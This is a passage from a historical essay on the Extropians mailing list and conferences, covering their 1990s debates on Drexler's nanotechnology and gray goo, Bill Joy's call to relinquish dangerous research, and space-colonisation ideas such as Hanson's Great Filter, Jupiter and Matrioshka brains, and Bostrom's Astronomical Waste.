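The panel probably never took place. It is missing from the institute's later page, and a British visitor, Darren Reynolds, did not mention it when he described the Sunday sessions for the list. At least three of the five panellists were at the conference, so a shortage of speakers does not fully explain its absence. The final programme has two sessions that were not in the June version, a talk by Bradbury called "Paths to Immortality" and a presentation by the Prometheus Project, a cryonics research scheme. The organisers may have given the panel's time to these sessions, in which case More put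 avoiding death ahead of settling space when he had to choose between them.

Extropians were still interested in space. Bradbury's talk covered "Jupiter brains" (computers the size of planets) and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations). *Extropy* published Szabo's article and two reviews of *The Millennial Project*, a book on colonising the galaxy. But most extropians seem to have expected to go to space once other technologies had made it cheap, and they did not need a conference to plan for that. People who wanted to work on space settlement had been able to join the L5 Society since the 1970s. A claim that the forum did important work on space therefore has to rest on the list and the magazine.

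### What email could not do

The conferences gave established scientists a reason to attend. Minsky delivered the keynote in 1995 and chaired a panel in 1997. Moravec and Drexler were natural guests because extropians had been arguing about their books for years, so their presence is better evidence that the group could attract its heroes than that it had standing in science generally. The biologists who came in 1999 are stronger evidence of wider respectability, although it is easy for scientists to accept an invitation to describe their research to an interested audience.

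The talks could also become papers that other people could cite, which was hardly possible with private emails. Carnegie Mellon still lists Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994) as pages 84 to 100 of the Extro 1 proceedings, edited by More. But printing could be slow. In October 1997 More told the list, in *History of transhumanism*, that the Extro 2 proceedings were "finally in print", at $30 a copy. This was 28 months after the conference, and Extro 3 had already taken place. The delay matters to anyone using the proceedings to show who had an idea first, since an author could have revised a 1995 talk before it went to press.

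The conferences also brought some press coverage. Wired News ran a story three days before Extro 3, and More (1997), in *MEDIA*, was pleased with it apart from a wrong date and a mention of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom he said he had never brought up. Some journalists took part in the conferences themselves. Bailey was on a panel at the one he covered, and Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, spoke at Extro 3. McClellan was more detached. He watched a local meeting in a Culver City flat, where members discussed what to do about the institute's shaky finances, and his article introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

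Much of the value was social. In his first announcement of Extro 3, More offered the company of "a couple of hundred other people who don't think your ideas are crazy". Non-members paid between $195 and $230 to attend, and students about half that, while the mailing list was free.

Some extropians in Silicon Valley also lived together. Whitaker held his party on the eve of Extro 1 at the Nexus, a shared house in Cupertino, and invited the cypherpunks too, whether or not they were going to the conference. By the following March, Geoff Dale, Dave Krieger and the programmer Romana Machado were living in another shared house, the Exclave in Sunnyvale. Machado told McClellan that they had moved in together to "increase each other's productivity".

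Extro 1 also drew people who worked in cryonics. Cryonics (1994), the magazine of Alcor, the largest cryonics organisation, reported that five Alcor staff and team members had to leave the conference early to help freeze a patient.

*my EXTRO 3 perspective* (Bishop, 1997) gives the fullest picture of what people did between sessions. Forrest Bishop posted this diary to the list two days after the conference. He went to a party in More's hotel room and had lunch with Drexler and Merkle on both days. Merkle told him that a nanotechnology conference had accepted his paper, or at least not rejected it. He discussed ways to blow up the Sun with Carl Feynman, danced, and argued about self-replicating factories while waiting for a shuttle. One of his highlights was that Minsky and Drexler had at last got their Alcor bracelets, which identify the wearer as a cryonics patient, "after years of prodding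 from friends". More confirmed that both men announced their cryonics arrangements at the conference.

The list was still a better place for criticism. Reynolds posted his first report before one in the morning, a few hours after Drexler's after-dinner speech. In *EXTRO-3* (Reynolds, 1997), he complained that a doctor had warned the audience against medical advice without research behind it, and had then given such advice himself. He also wondered why nobody asked whether people would gain more years of life by spending the price of cryonics on better food and exercise. He thought only one speaker on the gender panel had said anything about the future. Three days later, More replied on the list and partly agreed with him about the panel.

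Hanson enjoyed Extro 3 very much, but he never had one of the long conversations he had imagined would be the point of meeting in person. He did come away with a much clearer idea of people's personalities, which he expected to help him understand their emails.

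## What did they say about nanotechnology?

Nearly everything the extropians said about nanotechnology started from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in enormous numbers by chipping, melting or etching, while molecular technology would handle them individually. Drexler's evidence that this could work was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from instructions in a strand of RNA. He expected engineers to start by designing new proteins that could serve as motors and bearings, then use these to build a tiny robot arm that could handle single molecules.

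### Sixty-eight billion machines in ten hours

Drexler described a machine he called an assembler, and Freitas and Merkle reprint the description in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape controls the arm, and conveyors bring it molecules, which bond to the unfinished object when the arm moves them into place. Drexler thought even a million movements a second would be slow for an arm this short.

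A replicator is an assembler with everything else it needs to copy itself, including extra arms, a tape reader and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that it would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as some bacteria take.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. Each copy also makes copies, so the number of machines doubles every round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. The original machine working alone would make only 36 copies. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the 68.7 billion machines together weigh less than two milligrams. Another 30 doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring their total weight to more than a tonne.

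This doubling makes the technology both cheap and dangerous. The first replicator might be expensive to develop, but later ones would need only raw materials, energy and instructions, and could then build other things from the same inputs. Replicators become dangerous if they can feed on their surroundings instead of specially supplied chemicals. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book discussed it in only two paragraphs and a footnote, and popular outlets such as the magazine *Omni* spread the idea.

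The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that materials and energy never run short and that the copies keep working. Fourteen years after Drexler's book, Robert Freitas, who works on medical nanotechnology, studied such limits for a whole planet in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. He called the paper a first effort to analyse the risk quantitatively.

### Where the specialists met

Drexler's supporters were holding their own meetings before the Extropians had a mailing list. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986, held its first conference in October 1989. *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* lists speakers from DuPont, which helped pay for the event, and IBM, whose researcher spoke on positioning atoms. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors.

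Most of the last afternoon was about the consequences of nanotechnology. Merkle spoke on risk assessment, the economist Gordon Tullock on economic effects, and the political scientist Lester Milbrath on an environmentalist's hopes and fears. A panel then discussed what mistakes governments should avoid. MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992, so anyone could cite them while the Extropians list was still private. The extropians therefore did not start the discussion of nanotechnology's dangers.

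Public criticism of the technical case was slower to appear. In a debate in *Whole Earth Review*, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel challenged the technical details and Drexler replied (Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy, 1990). Kevin Kelly wrote in his introduction that critiques of whether the science could be done had been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

Foresight also held gatherings for its Senior Associates, who gave it money. Vetter (1994) described one in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, written for the public Usenet discussion group sci.nanotech. Over 70 associates attended. Drexler explained how to build large objects quickly by convergent assembly. A robot arm can join two parts into something the size of a bread box in about a second. Smaller arms can make each part from two smaller parts at least as fast, and so on down to single molecules. With a hundred such stages, the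 whole job takes about a hundred seconds. That is more than enough stages for a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 2⁸⁵ atoms.

At the same meeting Merkle said that four molecular tools might be enough to build almost any rigid structure of carbon and hydrogen. One tool would remove a hydrogen atom and another would add one. Researchers were still designing and modelling the tools. Ted Kaehler of Apple said that people knew how to make proteins but were poor at designing them, whereas they could design Merkle's bearings but not make them.

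Drexler gave two estimates of when the technology would arrive and called both conservative. He said that someone relying on it should plan on twenty years, and someone who feared a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. His keynote at Extro 3, "How to be Cautious and Conservative", may have similarly argued that the cautious assumption depends on which mistake would do more harm.

Not all of Foresight's discussions were public either. The programme for the May 1997 Senior Associates' meeting, in Foresight Institute's *1997 Foresight/IMM/CCIT Senior Associates Gathering*, described the meeting as off the record. Evidence about whether the specialists or the extropians had an idea first is therefore missing from both groups.

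The audiences for nanotechnology and extropianism overlapped. A columnist who went to a nanotechnology conference in Palo Alto in the early 1990s complained in *Brave New Worlds* that the same people kept turning up at meetings on artificial life, hacking and virtual reality. The Foresight Institute listed Extro 3 in its calendar and noted that "quite a few" of its members spoke there. But it also listed talks by Merkle at the research organisation RAND and by Drexler at a conference of quality auditors, so the specialists did not depend on extropians for an audience.

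### What the extropians wanted it for

The extropians mostly valued nanotechnology for what it would do for their other projects. Chislenko, who sent out a notice for Extro 3, mentioned it last in a list of ways to gain control over human biology, and manufacturing was not among the interests he listed. For the many members who had signed up for cryonics, molecular repair was the main hope of revival.

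Transhumanists also expected nanotechnology to help with AI. Hall's article in *Extropy* on molecular computers dealt with the hardware that artificial minds and uploads would need, and transhumanists reprinted it in an anthology two decades later. At Extro 3, the panel on AI was rather gloomy about progress, and Merkle proposed nanotechnology as the solution, though Reynolds could not tell whether he was joking. Bradbury then told the audience that people were working on a supercomputer, due around 2007, to help Drexler and Merkle with their research.

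### "Goo prophylaxis"

The 1997 public archive's longest argument about the dangers of nanotechnology began about two weeks after Extro 3, under the heading "Goo prophylaxis". A subscriber who signed himself 'gene had already made the pessimistic case in November 1996. He doubted that defensive machines could contain gray goo, and thought that at best they might protect a few humans while the rest of the biosphere turned to slime.

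Several people in the 1997 thread, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, worried less about accidents than about machines designed to attack, which Yudkowsky called "black goo". Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued that designers could rule out mutation, so that machines would not evolve into something their makers had not intended. Yudkowsky thought people could do without self-copying machines. For example, ten machines might be able to build an eleventh only while receiving instructions by remote signal.

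The main disagreement was over whether attack would be easier than defence. Yudkowsky thought it would, because destroying things is easier than making them. He pointed out that viruses often defeat the far more sophisticated human immune system. If attackers can always destroy one cell of a defended city, they can repeat this until nothing is left.

Finney replied that viruses live by reproducing, and that the destruction they cause is mostly a side effect. He argued that goo would also have to copy and protect itself, which would leave it as open to attack as its victims. He expected shifting "war zones" between fairly stable regions, where machines that cooperated might do better than those that fought everyone. Grant added that a self-copying weapon has to carry its copying machinery, while a factory can make goo-killers that don't need any.

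In posts that Yudkowsky quoted and answered, Sandberg proposed sealed compartments with diamond walls, and simple machines that would stick to goo and clump it together, as antibodies do. He argued that binding goo into an inert mass is much easier than building a machine that eats it. Yudkowsky conceded that this might give the defence an advantage, but he still worried about explosives and nuclear weapons. In case the attackers always won, he proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before releasing nanotechnology on Earth.

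Nobody in this exchange could settle whether defences would work against the goo, because nobody had a design for either. Yudkowsky admitted that the answer might depend on molecular details "of which I know nothing". He based part of his mental picture on Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which one stray particle can wreck a large structure.

Bostrom raised a different danger, that the first "nanopower" would be able to take over the world. Grant mocked this with imaginary posts from 1937 and 1337 that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder. He also mocked the idea that human-level AI would come a few seconds after nanotechnology and the singularity would arrive "just before lunch". Bostrom answered that this time one group might already be strong enough to stop others from competing.

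Carl Feynman, an engineer, gave the best reply in *Goo prophylaxis* (1997). He argued that nobody would go straight from living cells to diamond machinery. Building stiff materials precisely requires a stiff assembler, so engineers would have to work through a series of stages, starting with something like protein, which is about as stiff as nylon, and moving on to tougher polymers, quartz and sapphire. Each stage would take "thousands of genius-years", too much for anyone to do alone and in secret. By the time diamond weapons existed, the world would have years of experience with the weaker kinds.

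Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, agreed and added that open research should be able to keep up with secret projects unless governments spent large amounts of tax money on the secret ones. He took this as another reason to shrink the state. He also reminded the others that the technology did not exist, and expected biological weapons to kill perhaps millions of people long before nanotechnology became a serious threat.

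In September Bostrom posted a list of points on which he hoped everyone agreed. Sullivan, a subscriber at Caltech, answered "Nope". He saw no reason to assume that Drexler's machines were possible at all, and he doubted that the first nanopower would behave as game theory predicted. Feynman accepted that no large area should go without an immune system, but "utterly" disagreed that wiping out competitors would pay. Bostrom joked that he had been looking for a consensus of the wise, meaning people who largely agreed with him, and posted a revised list. It still included the claims that eliminating rivals would be rational for a power with no ethical motives, and that, without a global immune system, humanity would soon become extinct if most people could make their own nanotechnology.

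Finney accepted much of Bostrom's strategic reasoning but objected to the conclusion on ethical grounds. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union while it was the only country with atomic bombs, and he thought the world was very likely better off as a result. He also warned that a power that exterminated its rivals might become too paranoid to tolerate differences within itself. Bostrom replied that the dominant power could be a coalition open to everyone willing to cooperate. It would disarm states that refused and make sure they never acquired dangerous nanotechnology. He was defending something close to a world government, at least for weapons, on a list founded by libertarians.

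Bishop asked for a summary of the thread because he believed it contained "original work", and Bostrom said he planned to draw on it for a paper on nanotechnology and strategy. The thread discussed strategy in more depth than one would expect from a hobbyists' mailing list, although most of the discussion relied on analogies.

### Bill Joy's proposal to stop

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in Wired in April 2000. Joy had been alarmed to hear Ray Kurzweil describe intelligent robots as a near-term prospect. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals do harm on a scale that had previously required a state, and he called for people to "relinquish" the most dangerous research. He already knew the subject and had spoken at Foresight's first conference.

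Kurzweil answered Joy at Extro 5 in June 2001. According to Reason, he told the audience about an earlier debate between the two. He had opened it with a spoof press release in which Sun Microsystems promised to stop improving its computers because better ones would eventually destroy the human race. He argued that nobody can keep the good technologies and give up the bad ones, because they are the same technologies. Methods that could cure cancer could also produce pathogens. He expected people to develop defences, as they had against computer viruses, and to take more care over threats that might kill them.

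The comparison with computer viruses is weak because programmers usually write the defence after the first attack, and the victims survive to install it. Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard in 1997, when he said that a city's defences against goo had to be invulnerable.

Joy's proposal was also hard to put into practice. At the 1994 Foresight meeting, Jim Bennett, who ran a related policy institute, had reviewed the history of export controls and concluded that their three main problems were "enforcement, enforcement, and enforcement". Controls could gain time for research, but if they were too tight they would slow that research too. A worldwide ban would need even stronger enforcement.

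Not all of Joy's critics dismissed his fear. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* is a reply by an enthusiast who had spent months depressed about gray goo after reading Drexler.

### The scientists take the word

The word "nanotechnology" was becoming respectable by the late 1990s, though Drexler still wasn't. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called Foresight's November 1998 conference, where the Nobel laureate physicist Steven Chu was keynote speaker, a "raging success", but asked whether Drexler would be left behind.

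Government agencies were already defining the field differently. In February 1998 Mike Roco of the National Science Foundation invited researchers to hear the results of a worldwide study of nanotechnology, sponsored by eight US agencies and departments. The programme, reproduced in Foresight's calendar, had sessions on coatings, high-surface-area materials and functional devices but none on assemblers. Roco later helped create the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that President Clinton announced in January 2000.

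Pethokoukis writes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the initiative's supporters at first used Drexler's vision to promote it, but that the initiative never pursued that vision, possibly because of the fears in Joy's essay. Those fears are unlikely to be the main reason, since the 1998 study had left out assemblers two years before Joy published. His essay may have given scientists another reason to distance themselves from Drexler's vision.

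The best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Extropians already knew his objections in 1997, when Bishop raised them with Drexler over lunch at Extro 3. Drexler did not share them, but said it would be interesting to hear Smalley's keynote at Foresight's next conference.

Smalley made his case to a wide public in *Scientific American* in 2001, and he and Drexler debated it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. The encyclopedia entry *K. Eric Drexler* summarises Smalley's first objection as "fat fingers". To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold several atoms at once, and its fingers, also made of atoms, would not fit into the space. Smalley added that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers and would press reactive molecules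 together in the right position. He added that ribosomes already build things without fingers.

Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the machines would use. If they worked like enzymes, he argued, they would need water and could not make materials such as steel or silicon. If they did not, he said, Drexler had to explain what would replace enzymes. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning would, without water or any other solvent.

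Smalley's first objection missed part of the proposal, because Merkle's tools did not need to surround an atom with fingers. His second was much stronger. Drexler had told the Senior Associates in 1994 that nanotechnology, unlike AI or fusion, had no fundamental scientific questions left and needed only engineering. But researchers had tested the necessary reactions mainly in computer models, and it was a scientific question whether machines could carry out enough different reactions with few enough errors.

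Some extropians had doubts of their own. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo liked Drexler's diamond-like designs because they would be fairly simple to automate, but he suspected that a small self-copying machine of this kind might be impossible.

### What exists now

By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated the kind of assembler Drexler described, and the later of his two "conservative" dates had passed in 2014. Most commercial nanotechnology is materials science, such as the waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants that Pethokoukis mentions. Laboratories can move single atoms with microscope probes, but far too slowly and on far too small a scale for manufacturing.

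Drexler's supporters have also changed the design. The Foresight Institute describes a desktop "nanofactory" that would build products in stages, much like the convergent assembly of 1994. Its parts would not have to survive or copy themselves outdoors, which removes most of the risk of accidental goo, but someone could still use the factory to make weapons. Some people still think the technology is worth pursuing at long odds. Pethokoukis quotes Eli Dourado, who argued in 2022 that bringing it forward by a year would be worth about a trillion dollars even if it had only a one per cent chance of doubling the world's output.

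The most progress has come in protein design, where Drexler had expected engineers to start. In 1986 he wrote that the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. AI programs now do this well for many proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on predicting protein structures and designing new proteins. Carl Feynman's sequence of materials starts with protein and ends with diamond.

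## What did they say about space colonisation?

Carl Feynman had been interested in space since his teens. McCray names him among the thirty or so members of a Pasadena high school's L5 Society chapter, which invited speakers from Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Several others, including Keith Henson, moved from the 1970s space movement to nanotechnology or cryonics and kept the movement's ambitions.

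### From orbital towns to tiny probes

The space colonisation movement grew out of a question Gerard O'Neill asked his best Princeton students in 1969, which was whether the surface of a planet is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. O'Neill thought it wasn't, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a great deal of energy. He designed large sealed habitats for open space, each with its own ecosystem. He estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, not much more than Apollo's $25 billion, but his estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions.

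The L5 Society took its name from one of the points in space where gravitational forces balance and a settlement would stay in place. It never had more than about 5,000 members. Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant as an undergraduate, and published on asteroid mining and solar sails before he turned to nanotechnology. When he and his wife Christine Peterson, an L5 activist, set up the Foresight Institute, they looked for members first among space enthusiasts. Jim Bennett, who helped them, said they drew lessons from the L5 Society but did not copy it, because they did not want a mass movement.

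Space engineers already had their own meetings. O'Neill held the first at Princeton in May 1974, and three years later founded the Space Studies Institute to direct private donations to research. NASA's chief scientist gave the keynote at the eleventh Princeton conference in May 1993, a year before Extro 1. According to the Space Studies Institute's *Space Manufacturing 9* (1993), a speaker from General Dynamics presented a plan to land a crew of two on the Moon by 2000, mostly with existing rockets. John Lewis of the University of Arizona calculated that steam rockets running on water from asteroids could return 50 to 100 times their own mass, compared with about 2.4 times for the best lunar oxygen schemes. Theodore Hall of the University of Michigan showed that no staircase in a rotating habitat can feel equally steep to people going up and people coming down.

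The extropians were not the first to discuss space colonisation, and they added little to the engineering. They were more interested in the far future, and they imagined uploaded minds and AIs as the travellers. These would need no air or farmland, and a probe carrying one might weigh less than a kilogram. The probe could build copies of itself from whatever it found at the next star. The physicist Frank Tipler had already argued in an astronomy journal in 1980 that an advanced civilisation would send out self-copying probes, and that since none had arrived, no such civilisation existed.

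### The Great Filter

In his best-known essay, *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked what Tipler's puzzle implied about humanity's future. The essay has the date 15 September 1998 at the top and 15 September 1996 at the bottom, next to a Caltech email address, so he had probably put a version online two years before the usually cited date.

The absence of aliens is puzzling given how quickly probes could spread through the galaxy. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. If probes stopped every ten light years and spent a thousand years building copies, the crossing would take 20 million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so one expanding civilisation has had time to fill it hundreds of times over.

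Hanson expected readers to object that advanced beings might prefer to stay at home. He answered that expansion needs only a few willing colonists, and that their descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else's. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves and only peaceful ones survive. This would explain why we see no aliens only if it were true of almost every civilisation, and Hanson thought such theories were closer to "wishful thinking" than to social science.

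Hanson also argued that colonists would visibly change the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Astronomers see nothing like this and can explain what they see with ordinary physics. He concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe had produced a lasting expansion.

He then listed nine steps from dead matter to such an expansion:

1. the right star system
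2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. an explosion of colonisation

At least one step must be extremely unlikely, and Hanson called the combined obstacle the Great Filter. Biologists had plausible accounts of why each early step might be fairly easy, and technological optimists had a plausible account of why the last one might be too, but these accounts could not all be right.

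If the early steps were easy, the filter is probably still ahead of us, and humanity is likely to die out or get stuck before it spreads. Evidence of alien life would therefore be a bad sign for our future. In August 1996 scientists reported possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars. Hanson pointed out that if life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, the step to single cells must be easy, and optimists would have to find the filter somewhere else in our past. A radio signal from aliens would be worse, since it would show that others had got at least as far as we have.

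Hanson used an example about locks to explain why the fossil record can't settle which steps were hard, even though harder steps might be expected to take longer. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The first takes 36 seconds on average and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before, so the fifth takes 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour, the third takes an average of about 12 minutes, and about 14 minutes are left over at the end. The fourth and fifth also take an average of about 14 minutes each, so the times don't show that the fifth is harder than the fourth.

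We are like someone who opened every lock, since otherwise we would not be here to ask. Hanson's model predicts that hard steps will be spread roughly evenly through the history of life, and he found about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record. He settled on about nine hard biological steps and added two more, for getting the right planet and for surviving the present. If each of the eleven reduced the odds by a factor of 100, together they would reduce them by a factor of 10²², roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. Hanson suspected that most of the filter was in biology and so behind us, but under his own model the timing of the steps could not confirm this.

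The physicist Brandon Carter had published the core of this mathematics in 1983. Hanson credited him, and thanked him and several regulars from the Extropians list, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Forste and Sullivan, for comments. Hanson's main contribution was to connect the puzzle to decisions people make now, such as how much to spend on avoiding nuclear war.

Hanson's essay stayed on his website, but Bostrom brought its argument to readers of *MIT Technology Review* in 2008. *Where are they* considers the same two possibilities, that the filter is behind us or that it is ahead.

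Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on long-term risks, raised a problem for anyone who wants to act on the Great Filter argument. If nearly every civilisation at our stage fails, most of them presumably noticed the danger and took precautions. Any precaution we think of is therefore probably one that others tried without success. Knowing about the filter doesn't help, because they could have known about it too. Shulman is quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible.

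In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether there was a puzzle. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each factor. Suppose there are nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the middle value of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty about a fifth of the time, because a few very low values can make the product much smaller.

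The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how life begins. When the three allowed for them, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This weakens Hanson's claim that somebody's theory must be wrong, since the biologists may only have been too confident in theirs. It also makes the lack of any sign of aliens a weaker reason to fear the future. Hanson's point about Mars still holds, because life that began independently there would rule out one of the best candidates for a filter in our past.

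In a 2021 paper in *The Astrophysical Journal*, Hanson and three co-authors used his earlier model of hard steps to estimate how common expanding civilisations are and when we might meet one.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson's other paper on space, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), is about what colonists would be like after many generations at the frontier. Hanson announced it to the list on 17 March. He credited the starting point to Carl Feynman's remark that selection might determine how settlers there behave.

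In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, since nobody can enforce a claim against rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson's July 1998 version gives the number of seeds from one colony that survive the next trip as

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has accumulated by launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is how many seeds must leave for one to arrive. Suppose G is greater than one, so that colonies at the front more than replace themselves. Some of them could then launch a little earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G is exactly one and nobody can go any faster. If each colony launches a million seeds, all but one of them die on the way.

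Such losses make it worth spending a great deal on tougher seeds. If dust and radiation kill seeds at a constant rate per light year, and only one in a trillion survives the trip, halving the rate lets one in a million survive. Halving it again lets one in a thousand through. A thousand of the toughest seeds are therefore worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would use only what helped them to grow quickly and then leave. Anyone who stayed to build something large and lasting would fall behind the front. This could explain why a survey of 230 nearby stars had found no sign of anything intercepting even one per cent of their light. A wave of colonists might have passed through long ago and missed us. Hanson suggested that astronomers look for a distant wall of activity, a shortage of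 materials that support rapid growth, and the debris of crashed seeds.

Subscribers found weak points within days. Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions. Another subscriber, 'gene, asked where the artefacts were. Hanson doubted that the regions' interiors would stay untouched for long, and told 'gene that the colonists might have left before building anything visible.

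A year later Hal Finney made a stronger objection. The fast wave would leave behind stars and big planets, so a second wave could evolve to live on the leftovers. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, agreed and added that there might be a third and a fourth. He had already noted in the paper that a second wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have filled less than half as much space. A slower second wave only delays the problem, and Hanson accepted that everything would fill up eventually, but he argued that it might take longer than people assumed. By then the model no longer explained the empty sky by itself. It also required civilisations to be fairly recent.

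The planetary science journal *Icarus* asked Hanson to revise and resubmit the paper in March 1999, but it did not appear in a journal, and a later bibliography still lists it as unpublished. Hanson (2008) restated the argument for a general audience in *Year Million*, an anthology edited by Damien Broderick. He argued there that the outcome would depend on how well our descendants coordinate. If they could agree on rules before they spread out, selection would do less to shape what they became.

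The model also assumes many short hops. *Relativistic Colonization* summarises a later proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, in which one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe then copies itself and settles the stars around it. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that this takes only a few generations, so competitive pressure could lead to different strategies. On his blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*, Shulman in 2012 compared "Locusts", who care only about expanding, with "Eudaimonians", who fill the stars with happy lives. He thought the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast.

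### Computers the size of planets

The extropians also argued about what colonists would build. Their favourite answer in the early years was the "Jupiter brain", a computer with the mass of a planet. In August 1999 a subscriber asked who had invented the phrase. Sandberg traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter into computers to run copies of himself. Bradbury replied that Henson claimed no credit, and that Perry Metzger had probably coined the term on the private list, though only someone with the early messages could check. The science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon had imagined planet-sized minds decades earlier.

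In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) considered four physical limits on computers: how densely their parts can be packed, how fast the parts can switch, how long signals take to travel, and how much energy the machine needs and has to get rid of as heat. He applied these limits to several designs. One, "Zeus", is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A much larger diamond ball would collapse under its own weight. Nearly all of Zeus is cabling, with a layer of processors only 1,350 metres thick on top.

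Signal delay is a bigger problem than weight. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface, during which a processor that switches every picosecond, or trillionth of a second, goes through 30 billion steps. Sandberg returned to this problem in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015). In a human brain, signals take roughly as long to travel as neurons take to process them. A planet-sized brain with the same balance could manage only about 25 cycles a second, fewer than the 100 or so of a fast neuron. Such a machine seems better suited to running a vast number of small, fast minds than a single enormous one. When another subscriber claimed in 1998 that tiny posthumans would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain, Hanson replied that the fair contest was between one Jupiter brain and 10³⁰ posthumans weighing a gram each.

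Sandberg's second design, "Uranos", is a swarm of machines orbiting a star at the same distance as the Earth orbits the Sun. It has far more energy than Zeus and can erase far more bits per second. Sandberg put the advantage at a factor of 10²², but his figures for the two machines give about 3 × 10¹³.

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, thought that the Jupiter brain, a solid planet-sized computer, was already obsolete. He argued that it would melt if it used all of a star's power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed building the computer as nested shells around the star instead. The innermost shell would run hot and fast, the next would run on its waste heat, and so on outwards. He estimated that this could use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell, and provide at least a thousand trillion times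 the thinking capacity of the whole human population. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, because he believed that an idea needs "a cool name" to become popular.

In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) acknowledged several sources for the concept. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1960 that a civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of objects to collect its light, and Drexler had supplied the molecular machinery. The idea that one layer could live off another's waste came from microbiology, where one organism feeds on what another produces.

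Sandberg's paper went through anonymous review and appeared in the movement's *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bradbury took his idea to a bioastronomy conference in Hawaii in 1999, although he told the list that his paper was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. It later became a chapter in *Year Million*. Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* notes that Charles Stross used a Matrioshka brain in his novel *Accelerando* (2005). Scientists have since proposed other computers on this scale. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a plan to make them from the carbon-rich dust that ageing stars blow into space.

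Bradbury and Hanson disagreed about what these giant minds would want. Bradbury believed that advanced life would prefer to hide and would lose interest in spreading, which fitted his view that signal delays gave a Matrioshka brain diminishing returns as it grew. In 2003 Hanson replied that Bradbury had projected his own desires onto aliens and misunderstood evolution. He argued that unless a single power controlled the universe, the future would belong to whoever left the most descendants. Bradbury may have been right that a single mind gains less and less by growing, but it could still send out copies of itself.

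### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, an article in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) applied this material to a question in moral philosophy, what we lose by not colonising space sooner. For one of his estimates he used a figure from Bradbury's notes, that a star with a planet-sized computer could support 10⁴² operations a second. He assumed a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, enough for 10³⁸ minds. If each life lasts a century, we lose 10³⁸ possible lives for every century of delay.

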